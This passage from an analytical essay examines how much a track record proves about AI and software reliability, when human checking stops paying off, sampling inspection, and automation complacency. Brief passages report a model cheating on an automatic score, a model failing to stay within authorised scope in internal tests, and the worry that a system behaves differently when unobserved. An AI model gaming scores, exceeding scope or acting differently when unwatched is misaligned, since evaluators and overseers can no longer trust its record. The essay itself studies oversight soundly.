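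If they are right, a short record has been enough in aviation because people had first examined the requirements, code and tests, and had good reason to think the software was correct. A company that stopped examining new designs because its record was good would lose part of what made the record convincing. It could seek the same confidence from other evidence, such as a machine-checked proof or the success of earlier products made in the same way. But Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, found that even very dependable predecessors improve confidence in a new product "only modestly".

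Worst-case methods can also be too pessimistic. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a case in which the assessor has claimed so little at the start that one failure counts as very strong evidence that the software hardly ever works. No engineer would draw that conclusion from one failure in a million uses. More detailed starting claims avoid this problem, but someone has to justify them.

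### Outputs that fail together

The calculations so far treat each output as independent evidence, but a machine's outputs may share the same errors. If a program uses the wrong figure for an alloy's strength when designing 300 brackets, all 300 will share that mistake. Suppose 300 outputs come in 10 batches of 30, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole. The record then contains only 10 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

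Even a suspicion that the tests aren't independent can matter a great deal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates worst-case confidence for an assessor who has this doubt. Confidence rises at first as the system passes more tests, then falls towards zero. The fall makes some sense, because an extremely long run of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another. It doesn't happen if the assessor has reason to think the system might be faultless, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which uses the example of a simple protection system for a nuclear reactor.

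### When the next design is different

A record of success predicts the next case only if that case resembles the past ones in the ways that matter. Engineers have learned from failures that they can't always tell whether it does.

The guidance software on the European rocket Ariane 4 worked well, and engineers reused it on Ariane 5, which picked up horizontal speed much faster after launch. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software could store for it. No Ariane 4 flight had produced a number that large. The guidance unit shut down about 37 seconds after ignition. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that the calculation served no purpose on Ariane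 5 after lift-off, and that nobody had tested the unit with the new rocket's trajectory.

The safety record that preceded the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, was misleading even about the past. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reused software from older models. One of these, the Therac-20, had independent hardware that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. The company left much of this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), recount how a physicist in Chicago later found one of the same faults in a Therac-20, where it had blown fuses without hurting anyone. The software and hardware together had kept the older machine safe, but people had credited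 its record to the software.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar software that lands an aircraft automatically is to software that controls it throughout the flight. They knew of no convincing way to measure this. The question is harder to answer for an AI system that people use because it proposes things nobody has tried.

A record of success can also become less relevant even if the machine stays the same, because success can lead people to give it harder work. Suppose a system makes errors in 0.1% of familiar tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of its tasks are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is about 0.6%, and its users may trust it with more. If half of its tasks are then unfamiliar, the rate rises to about 5%.

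### New versions

AI companies often replace their models, and each new version is a new system. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a repair to ordinary software can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. The only way they saw to be confident that it hadn't was to run the repaired program for a long time. A newly trained model may differ from the old one in far more places than a repaired program differs from the original.

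In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its version number suggests a small step from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing that month. OpenAI found the problem because it tested the new model instead of relying on how the old one had behaved.

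The old record still counts for something if there is reason to think that the new version is at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much. Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 uses and an assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before anyone tests the new system, the worst-case chance that it fails on its next use is

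1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 10%

Almost all of this figure comes from the 10% doubt about the change. If the assessor is 99% sure, the figure is 1.1%. A longer record for the old version would barely change either number.

Littlewood and colleagues also found that people who are certain a new system is better than the old one can still be too optimistic about it if they start from the old system's record and then update on tests of the new one. Clean tests are weaker evidence against small faults than against large ones. Suppose the old system had a 50% chance of being faultless and a 50% chance of failing on one use in 10. After 50 clean tests of the new system, an assessor who starts from these figures would put the chance of failure on the next use at about 0.05%, because a fault that large would very probably have shown up. But if the improvement has only made the fault rarer, so that a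 faulty new system fails on one use in 50, it would pass all 50 tests more than a third of the time. The chance of failure on the next use would then be about 0.5%, ten times higher.

The same limit appears when a system stays the same but its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for a self-driving vehicle. After 200 clean scenarios in a new setting, worst-case confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, and adding more of them after that makes little difference.

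An AI company could avoid much of this by keeping one version of a model in service for years. Aviation accumulates long records partly because its designs change slowly. But the company and its customers would give up the improvements in newer models.

### Failures that nobody counts

The 3/n rule assumes that the checks catch every defect. If they catch only a share d, the upper bound on the defect rate becomes roughly 3/(n × d). After 300 clean checks, that bound is about 1.25% if the checks catch 80% of defects, and about 10% if they catch only 10%. If people stop checking, n stops growing, however many outputs the machine produces.

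Even when people check an output, it is sometimes hard to tell whether it was a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a safety monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. To find out, someone has to model what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the model. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log which counts failures without recording their type, such as whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously. Drug and engineering records also leave some outcomes unknown, because people who reject a machine's design usually never learn whether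 it would have worked.

Other failures take years to appear. Doctors began giving pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol in the 1940s, but researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. Fast-growing use makes this problem worse, since most of a machine's outputs will be recent. Suppose a system's total output doubles every year and a harm takes five years to show. By the time the system has produced 1,000 designs, only about 31 are old enough to have revealed the harm. A clean record on 1,000 designs would normally support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but for this harm it supports only a claim of below 9%.

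### Scores that a machine can game

People often measure an AI system's record with an automatic score, and the system may find a way to score well without doing the task. METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in some attempts, and its result depended on how METR counted them. METR did not consider the figures robust.

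The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. In a made-up example, a model makes 100 attempts, of which 60 are honest successes, 20 are cheats that the scoring program accepts, and 20 are failures. Its success rate is 80% if the cheats count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% if they are left out. Evaluators who didn't notice the cheating would report 80% and have no reason to doubt it.

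A more general worry is that a system that can detect when people are checking it may behave differently when they are not. Its checked outputs would then be unrepresentative of the rest, and checking more of them would not help.

### Records on small predictions

The billion-hour calculation concerns whole aircraft systems, and new drugs take years to succeed or fail. But AI systems also make many smaller predictions that people can test quickly, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein or how far a bracket bends under a load. A laboratory that tested 3,000 such predictions and found all of them accurate enough could support a claim of an error rate below 0.1% long before the first resulting drug finished its trials.

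Butler and Finelli provide some support for this. A reliability target that would take over a million years to test in a system handling ten inputs a second would take 16 days in one handling one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warn that tests of slow systems usually take longer than that, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right. But an AI tool that produces a few designs a month is much closer to the slow system than a flight computer is. Söhnlein and Saglietti argue that records on individual software components can also greatly reduce the testing a whole system needs.

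Another advantage of predictions about physical things is that engineers can measure how far off they are. If a program predicts that a bracket will bend by 10 millimetres and it bends by 11, engineers learn something about the program's accuracy even though nothing has failed. A record of measured errors can therefore reveal problems that a record of passes and failures would miss. This works less well for software, because a tiny change in input can turn a correct answer into a disastrous one.

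A record of accurate small predictions is weaker evidence that the whole product will work. If a design depends on 100 predictions, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 10%. The design can also pass verification but fail validation, so a drug may not work even if every prediction behind it was right.

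## When does another human check stop being worth its cost?

A record of 3,000 outputs without an error can support the claim that a machine's error rate is below 0.1%. Whether that is low enough to stop checking depends on how much a check costs and how much damage a missed defect does.

### The break-even error rate

Let q be the machine's error rate and s the detection rate of a human check. Let k be the cost of one check, including any delay, and L the loss that people avoid when the check finds a defect. The chance that a check finds a defect is q × s, so it saves q × s × L on average. The check is worth doing if this is more than k. The two amounts are equal at the break-even error rate:

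q* = k / (s × L)

In an invented example, a firm pays $20,000 to have a person check a design, the check finds 60% of defects, and a defect that reaches use costs $50 million. Then

q* = 20,000 / (0.60 × 50,000,000) = 1/1,500

If more than one design in 1,500 is defective, the check pays for itself. If fewer are, it costs more than it saves.

By the 3/n rule, the firm would need about 4,500 clean checks to claim with 95% confidence that its machine's error rate is below 1 in 1,500, if the checks caught every defect. Because they catch only 60%, it would need about 7,500, which would cost $150 million at $20,000 each. A firm that cares only about its average costs could stop sooner. If it starts from Laplace's assumption that every error rate is equally likely, its estimate of the machine's rate falls below 1 in 1,500 after about 2,500 clean checks.

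The break-even rate is sensitive to all three inputs:

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,500 |
| Delay raises the cost of a check to $40,000 | 1 in 750 |
| The detection rate falls to 30% | 1 in 750 |
| The check also rejects 2% of good designs, at $500,000 each | 1 in 1,000 |
| A later physical test would catch 75% of the defects anyway | 1 in 375 |
| A new tool cuts the cost of a check to $2,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

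The detection rate may well fall as machines improve, because people tend to miss more defects when defects are rare. A better machine would then weaken the case for human checks both by leaving fewer defects to find and by making the checker worse at finding them. The row on physical testing suggests that firms will usually stop reading designs before they stop testing them, because a defect that the reader misses will probably lead only to a failed test if a good test comes later.

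### When somebody else bears the loss

The firm in the example may not bear the whole $50 million loss. If it bears a tenth and customers or the public bear the rest, its own break-even rate is 1 in 150, and it will want to stop checking long before society would want it to.

If the true error rate is 1 in 300, each check prevents an average loss of $100,000, of which the firm would have borne $10,000. The check costs $20,000, so the firm saves money by dropping it, even though the check saves society as a whole five times what it costs.

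Bankruptcy alone can produce a gap this large. If one defect in 100 causes a $5 billion disaster and the other 99 do no harm, the average loss per defect is $50 million. But a firm worth $500 million can't lose more than that in a disaster, so its own average loss is $5 million. Liability law, compulsory insurance or a regulator that requires the check can narrow the gap.

A regulator can also keep checking after the check has stopped being worthwhile. This will happen if its staff leave most of the harm from delay out of k. That harm is easy to leave out because the public blames the regulator for harmful products it approved but rarely notices the good products it delayed.

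### How long should a check take?

So far the only choice has been whether to do a check of fixed size, but a person reading an AI system's work can also decide how long to look. Lijo (2026) calculates how long the check should last in *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 preprint. Solomon Lijo is an independent researcher who works on AI software, and he prepared the paper with substantial help from the AI model Claude.

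In his model, a worker receives a draft that has a defect with probability q and searches it for V minutes. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute is the same however long the worker has already looked. The detection rate after V minutes is therefore

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

A defect takes R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and costs c minutes later if it escapes. The worker chooses V to keep the expected total as low as possible. Each extra minute is less likely to turn anything up, because a defect that was there has probably come to light already. The worker should stop when the next minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected trouble, which happens at

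V = κ × ln(q/q*), where q* = κ/(c − R)

This q* is the break-even rate from before, applied to the first minute of checking. Checking uses one minute of the worker's time, has about a 1/κ chance of finding a defect if there is one, and avoids a loss of c − R if it finds it. If q is below q*, the worker shouldn't check at all.

Lijo's example has a defect that takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to put right if it escapes. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. His formulas then give these results for machines of different quality:

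| Machine's error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

As the machine's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, just as many defects escape, because the worker spends far less time checking. Fewer defects escape only after the error rate drops below 0.85%, when the worker has stopped checking.

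Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate. While the worker is still checking, each tenfold improvement removes the same 11.5 minutes, whether it takes the machine from 90% to 99% accuracy or from 99% to 99.9%. (The second of these steps would save that much only if escaped defects were costly enough to put the break-even rate below 0.1%.)

Before a worker stops checking, they need evidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo puts this at 352 clean audits, assuming that an audit misses nothing. A long run of clean ordinary checks would prove little, because near the break-even rate the worker looks for less than a minute and finds 15% of defects. In the same model, finding 95% of defects takes 15 minutes a draft, and the worker would need about 370 such audits, or some 93 hours of work. To build a record that justifies stopping, people therefore have to check more carefully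 than the next draft alone would warrant.

### Trusting the machine too much

Lijo also considers a worker who misjudges a machine's error rate. If the true rate is 10% and the worker believes it is 1%, the worker checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. Counting the time that other people spend dealing with the extra defects, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more than it should, despite the shorter check. A worker who makes the opposite mistake, believing the error rate is ten times higher than it is, wastes only 7 minutes a draft.

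The general result, that over-trust makes work faster and worse, holds for any relationship between checking time and detection. The logarithmic rule holds only if each draft has at most one important defect, every repair works, and there are no false alarms. The chance of finding a defect must also stay constant from minute to minute, so the rule fails if the first few minutes catch the obvious mistakes and the rest are much harder to find. If the worker stops looking after finding one defect, slightly more defects escape as machines improve. They escape in 0.60% of drafts when the error rate is 30%, and in 0.84% when it is 2%.

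To me, the least realistic assumption about firms seems to be that the worker counts the full cost of a missed defect, including the cost to others.

If a worker counts only a tenth of the 600 minutes, the break-even error rate rises from 0.85% to 10%, so the worker would stop checking a machine that gets one draft in ten wrong.

Lijo has tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers and none on people. But he has reanalysed an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Lijo calculates that using AI on this task saved time overall only if somebody could later catch and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes. The consultants may have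 trusted the AI too much, but he notes that they could also have judged it correctly and checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them.

### Handing over the work

Lijo's worker always uses the AI, whereas *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is almost always none or all. A small improvement in the AI can therefore move the worker from doing every task by hand to handing over every task unchecked.

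In their example, a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand, and success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure. The worker is quick, spending only 1 point of effort on a task, but is bad at spotting an AI system's mistakes. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, handing over a task loses the worker 1.4 points on average and saves 1 point of effort, so the worker keeps doing tasks by hand. If the AI improves to 68%, handing over a task loses 0.98 points and still saves 1. The worker now hands over every task and checks none of them, because somebody so bad at spotting mistakes gains too little from checking to justify the effort. The success rate drops from 75% to 68%, so the employer, who has more at stake than the worker, is worse off with the better AI.

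People who already use AI stop checking more gradually as it becomes more reliable. With the same values, a worker of moderate speed and skill at checking makes 67% of the maximum checking effort when the AI succeeds 65% of the time, 26% when it succeeds 80% of the time, and none at 87.5% or above. The abrupt change comes when people first hand over the work. This change also becomes gradual if handing over a larger share of tasks creates growing difficulties, such as fitting AI into the rest of the job.

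Huang and colleagues illustrate how to estimate their model's values with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI, which cut the time taken by about a third. This is the same pattern of faster but less accurate work, though the difference in accuracy is only two cases. The paper also shows that workers check under a wider range of conditions when an employer can observe the checking and pays them for it.

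### Checking only a sample

Both models assume a constant error rate. But the rate can rise suddenly when a company releases a new version or gives the machine harder work, and a firm that has stopped checking may not find out until something fails. Checking a random sample is a compromise between checking everything and nothing.

For decades, factories have checked fewer items after a run of good ones. Harold Dodge, a quality-control engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for this in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943). Inspectors check every item until they have seen *i* in a row without a defect. They then check a random fraction *f* of the items. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything.

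If inspectors catch every defect in the items they check, the average share of items they check is

f / [f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^i]

where (1 − q)^i is the chance that i items in a row are clean. With i = 100 and f = 10%, the plan gives:

| Error rate | Share of items checked | Escaped defects, as a share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |
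| 10% | almost 100% | 0.002% |

The inspectors check few items when the machine is good and nearly all of them when it is bad, and nobody has to know the error rate in advance. The most defects escape when the error rate is about 2%, and even then they affect only about 1.1% of items.

The plan also limits the damage from a sudden change. If an update raises a machine's error rate from 0.1% to 5%, inspectors checking one item in ten will find a defective one after about 200 items on average. By then they will have missed about nine others. A firm that had stopped checking would keep releasing defective items, about one in every 20, until customers complained.

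These figures depend heavily on the inspectors' detection rate. If inspectors find only 60% of the defects in the items they check, about 2.9% of items have an undetected defect at an error rate of 5%, instead of 0.25%. The plan also requires many items. A company that designs 12 drug molecules a year would take more than eight years to see 100 clean ones in a row, and its design software would have changed many times by then. Sampling suits code changes and small laboratory predictions much better than finished drugs or aircraft.

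### More designs, more defects

The break-even rule applies to one design at a time, so it does not limit total harm. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a hypothetical example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI but makes mistakes half as often because of better screening. Harmful approvals still rise by 50%, for example from 20 among 1,000 applications to 30 among 3,000.

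The increase is larger if reviewers can't keep up. In the earlier case, 1,000 designs had 20 defects, and a check that caught 80% of them missed 4. With three times as many designs and half the error rate, there are 30 defects. If hurried reviewers catch only 60% of them, they miss 12, three times as many as before.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites Frakes and Wasserman, who found that when a promotion cut the hours a patent examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The number of applications can also surge. Japan's patent office received 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting.

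Doubling the number of reviewers at an agency delays overload by only 2.6 years if the incoming work grows by 30% a year. Naito would rather limit the incoming work, for instance by capping how many applications each verified person can submit. He describes his framework as uncalibrated, and it covers fields where anyone can submit and no mechanical check can establish whether a submission is correct.

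A rise in harmful approvals doesn't by itself mean people are worse off. If the agency in Naito's example also approves three times as many useful products, the harm per useful product has halved, and the extra benefits could easily outweigh 10 more harmful approvals. Naito replies that where failures are severe, people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of failures. That seems right for disasters that could destroy confidence in a whole industry, but less convincing for new drugs, where patients also die waiting for treatments.

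### Cheap work and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. For each task they compare the cost of having a machine do it with the cost of having a person check the result. In simplified form:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is clear / expert's experience

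The cost to automate falls as companies add computing power and data, but no similar force lowers the cost to verify. A programmer can see within milliseconds that a program has failed to compile, while the outcome of a venture-capital investment takes years to become clear. Experienced people can judge sooner whether something will work, but they are paid more. If an expert with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times the wage, verification becomes 50% more expensive.

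Firms use a machine when it is cheaper than a worker, and can afford to check its work when checking costs less than the most they would pay for safety. Catalini and colleagues expect a growing number of tasks to meet the first condition but not the second, and call this area the "Runaway Risk Zone".

They argue that using unchecked work in this zone is rational for each firm. The firm gets the savings at once, and the work looks good on whatever the firm measures. Much of the harm comes later or falls on other people, as it did for the firm that bore a tenth of its losses. A competitor that pays for checking has higher costs and sees little benefit until something goes wrong.

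Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink, for two reasons. People learn to judge work by doing its simpler parts, which firms automate first. And when experts correct a machine's output, they produce data that developers use to train a successor that needs less of their help.

They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting it. This supports the first step of the argument, that firms are hiring fewer beginners. It is too early to tell whether this will lead to a shortage of experts later, partly because firms may need fewer of them.

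Any shortage of experts would also take a long time to develop. If a profession trains people for 10 years, they then work as experts for 30, and it halves its intake today, the number of experts stays the same for 10 years and is down by only 17% after 20 years. A shortage could come sooner in young fields, or if experienced people leave early. A shortage would raise k and probably lower s, so the break-even error rate would rise and firms would have reason to stop checking earlier.

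### Could human checking get much cheaper?

Catalini and colleagues base their two cost curves on theory and don't fit them to data. Their theory depends heavily on the assumption that human checking can't get much cheaper. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology".

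Some evidence suggests that human review limits how much AI can speed up work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers did not speed up enough to handle three times as many code changes, so the company let more changes skip human review. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, according to Lijo. If experts spend that long reviewing every attempt, even an AI that works instantly can't make them more than about 3.7 times faster.

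People have greatly reduced the work of checking in the past by changing what they check. Chip designers stopped simulating most of their gates once a program could prove that the gates matched the design description. Jarred Sumner accepted a million lines of translated code mostly because it passed tests. In both cases, people spent their time on the description or the tests, and a program did the repetitive part.

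Catalini and colleagues have an answer to this, but it weakens their claim. In their framework, once somebody turns a check into a measurable procedure, such as a software test, it no longer counts as verification and becomes part of the work that machines do. The checks that remain are therefore expensive partly by definition. The important question is how much checking will remain, which will differ between fields. Little may remain for a chip's gates, where a program can compare two exact descriptions, but much more will remain for a drug, because nobody can write down in advance everything it might do to a patient.

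The authors expect some relief from tools that summarise a machine's behaviour so an expert can review it quickly, and from simulated practice that trains experts faster. In Lijo's model, a tool that halves the average time to find a defect, from 5 minutes to 2.5, also halves the break-even error rate, to about 0.42%. With a machine that errs 10% of the time, the worker checks for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and half as many defects escape. A better machine does not bring both gains while people are still checking it. Faster checking also keeps human checks worthwhile for longer. In the example of the $20,000 check, a tool that cut the cost to $2,000 would justify checking until the error rate fell to 1 in 15,000.

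## How well do people check a machine that is rarely wrong?

The break-even calculations used a fixed human detection rate, usually 60% or 80%. In practice, the rate depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. As errors become rarer, people tend to miss a larger share of them and have less reason to look for them.

### Complacency and rare errors

Automation complacency is the decline in people's monitoring of a machine that has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). They had 24 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with most faults. When it missed one, the participants had to notice and step in.

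One group used a system whose reliability stayed constant, and they caught about a third of the faults it missed. The other group, whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes, caught about 80%.

Even at its best the system missed about one fault in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people would check a machine that errs once in a thousand tasks. The participants also had two other jobs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the gauges as the only task, participants were very good at catching the faults the system missed, whether or not its reliability varied. An engineer who reviews AI designs in between other work may therefore miss far more errors than one who does nothing else.

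People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if searching is their only task. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything spend less time looking and need a clearer sign before they report that something is there.

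A better machine still helps here, even though people miss a larger share of its defects. If 10% of outputs are defective and people miss 16% of the defects, 1.6% of all outputs have a defect that nobody catches. If 1% are defective and people miss 30%, the figure is 0.3%. The tenfold drop in defects reduces missed defects about fivefold.

Some of the misses in such experiments are hasty key presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff reported in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. But Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found it among radiologists doing their normal work. They slipped mammograms with known outcomes into a hospital's screening programme, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists missed 12% when they read the same mammograms in a test session where half the cases were cancers.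 Reading a proof or a stress calculation is a different kind of search, so the miss rates may differ.

### Do people work less when they get better advice?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. He told the second group how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

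| Help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| "Bad" AI | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| "Good" AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| "Perfect" AI | almost 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the good AI were less accurate than those with the bad one, but the evidence is weak. The gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were, the gap is larger, but its statistical significance is still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). There is much clearer evidence that recruiters spent longer on each application, by about 11 seconds, when they knew their AI was worse.

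It is less clear that the extra effort helped. Accepting every recommendation from the good AI would have made the recruiters right 85% of the time, but they followed it in about 74% of cases and were right 74% of the time. In his blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins asks whether it is better when the human isn't paying attention, and for this task it seems to be.

Dell'Acqua's theory doesn't predict this, because it assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always gets the right answer. Under that assumption, an AI does harm only when it is good enough for recruiters to stop checking but still makes mistakes. A useless AI does no harm because the recruiter checks everything, and a perfect AI does none because it makes no mistakes. The assumption is reasonable for an expert who can reliably spot a bad design if they look hard enough, but not for recruiters who are right 72% of the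 time on their own.

Newer experiments have tested experts with AI systems they use at work. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got correct advice. Part of that gap comes from losing good advice, but we don't know how much, because the trial had no group working without AI.

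*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Rosalia Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 29 experienced developers reviewed programs that contained planted bugs. Those who started from an AI-written review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than developers who worked alone, but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

Developers check a tool when they have reason to doubt it. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced developers as they did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line it wrote. The tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Coding agents are far better now, and users let them do much more without approval.

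### What it costs to pay for attention

Some of this is a rational response to incentives. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which a firm has to pay people more to check AI carefully as the AI becomes more reliable.

In a simple illustration, a careful check costs a worker $50 of effort and finds 80% of errors. The firm can't see whether the worker has checked, so it pays a bonus whenever the final output turns out to be correct. The worker will get the bonus most of the time anyway. Checking changes the outcome only if the machine has made an error and the worker finds it, which has a chance of q × s, where q is the error rate and s the detection rate. If the effort costs k, the bonus must be at least

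B = k / (q × s)

| Machine's error rate | Bonus needed for each correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $625 |
| 1% | $6,250 |
| 0.1% | $62,500 |

This can stop a firm from buying checks that are worth far more than they cost. Suppose an escaped defect costs the firm $50 million. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check that takes $50 of effort prevents an average loss of $40,000. But the firm would have to pay $62,500 on nearly every output to get the check done, so it would do better without it.

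The bonus is so large because the firm pays it on all the outputs that would have been right anyway. A fine would be much cheaper for the firm. It could pay the worker $62.50 for each output and charge $62,500 for each error the worker misses. A careful worker would miss one error in 5,000 outputs, so the fines would average $12.50 an output and the worker would keep $50 for the effort. Few employees could pay such a fine. But an engineer who can lose a licence over a bad design faces a similar penalty, so the paradox should be weaker in professions with personal liability.

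This example leaves out some of the choices a firm has in Bastani and Cachon's analysis. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the firm may delay adopting AI, rely on AI alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because people stay more engaged with it. Bastani and Cachon also find that firms benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check. The example doesn't capture this benefit because it treats every output as equally likely to be wrong.

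Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, using a model in which workers choose how much effort to make and pay can't fall below zero. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/q, as in the table. They also prove that every other payment rule based only on accuracy eventually becomes unaffordable as errors get rarer. But the minimum they derive for these other rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, which triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

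The firm can spend far less by paying one large bonus only if a whole batch of 1,000 outputs contains no errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean batch is 37% if the worker checks nothing and 82% if the worker checks everything. A bonus of about $111,000 makes checking worthwhile, and it costs the firm about $91 an output on average instead of $62,500. The worker has to accept the risk of checking everything and still missing the bonus, and the firm has to learn eventually whether all 1,000 outputs were right. If the error rate fell a hundredfold, the same scheme would cost about $6,300 an output.

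These are models of workers who care only about pay and effort, but many people check carefully because they take pride in their work or would be ashamed to miss something. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms aren't enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but this is a psychological claim that such a model can't establish.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

A reviewer can also introduce errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of a machine's errors but also wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs. If the machine errs 10% of the time, the reviewer fixes 80 of every 1,000 outputs and spoils 9. If it errs 1% of the time, the reviewer fixes 8 and spoils about 10, so the machine alone would produce fewer errors.

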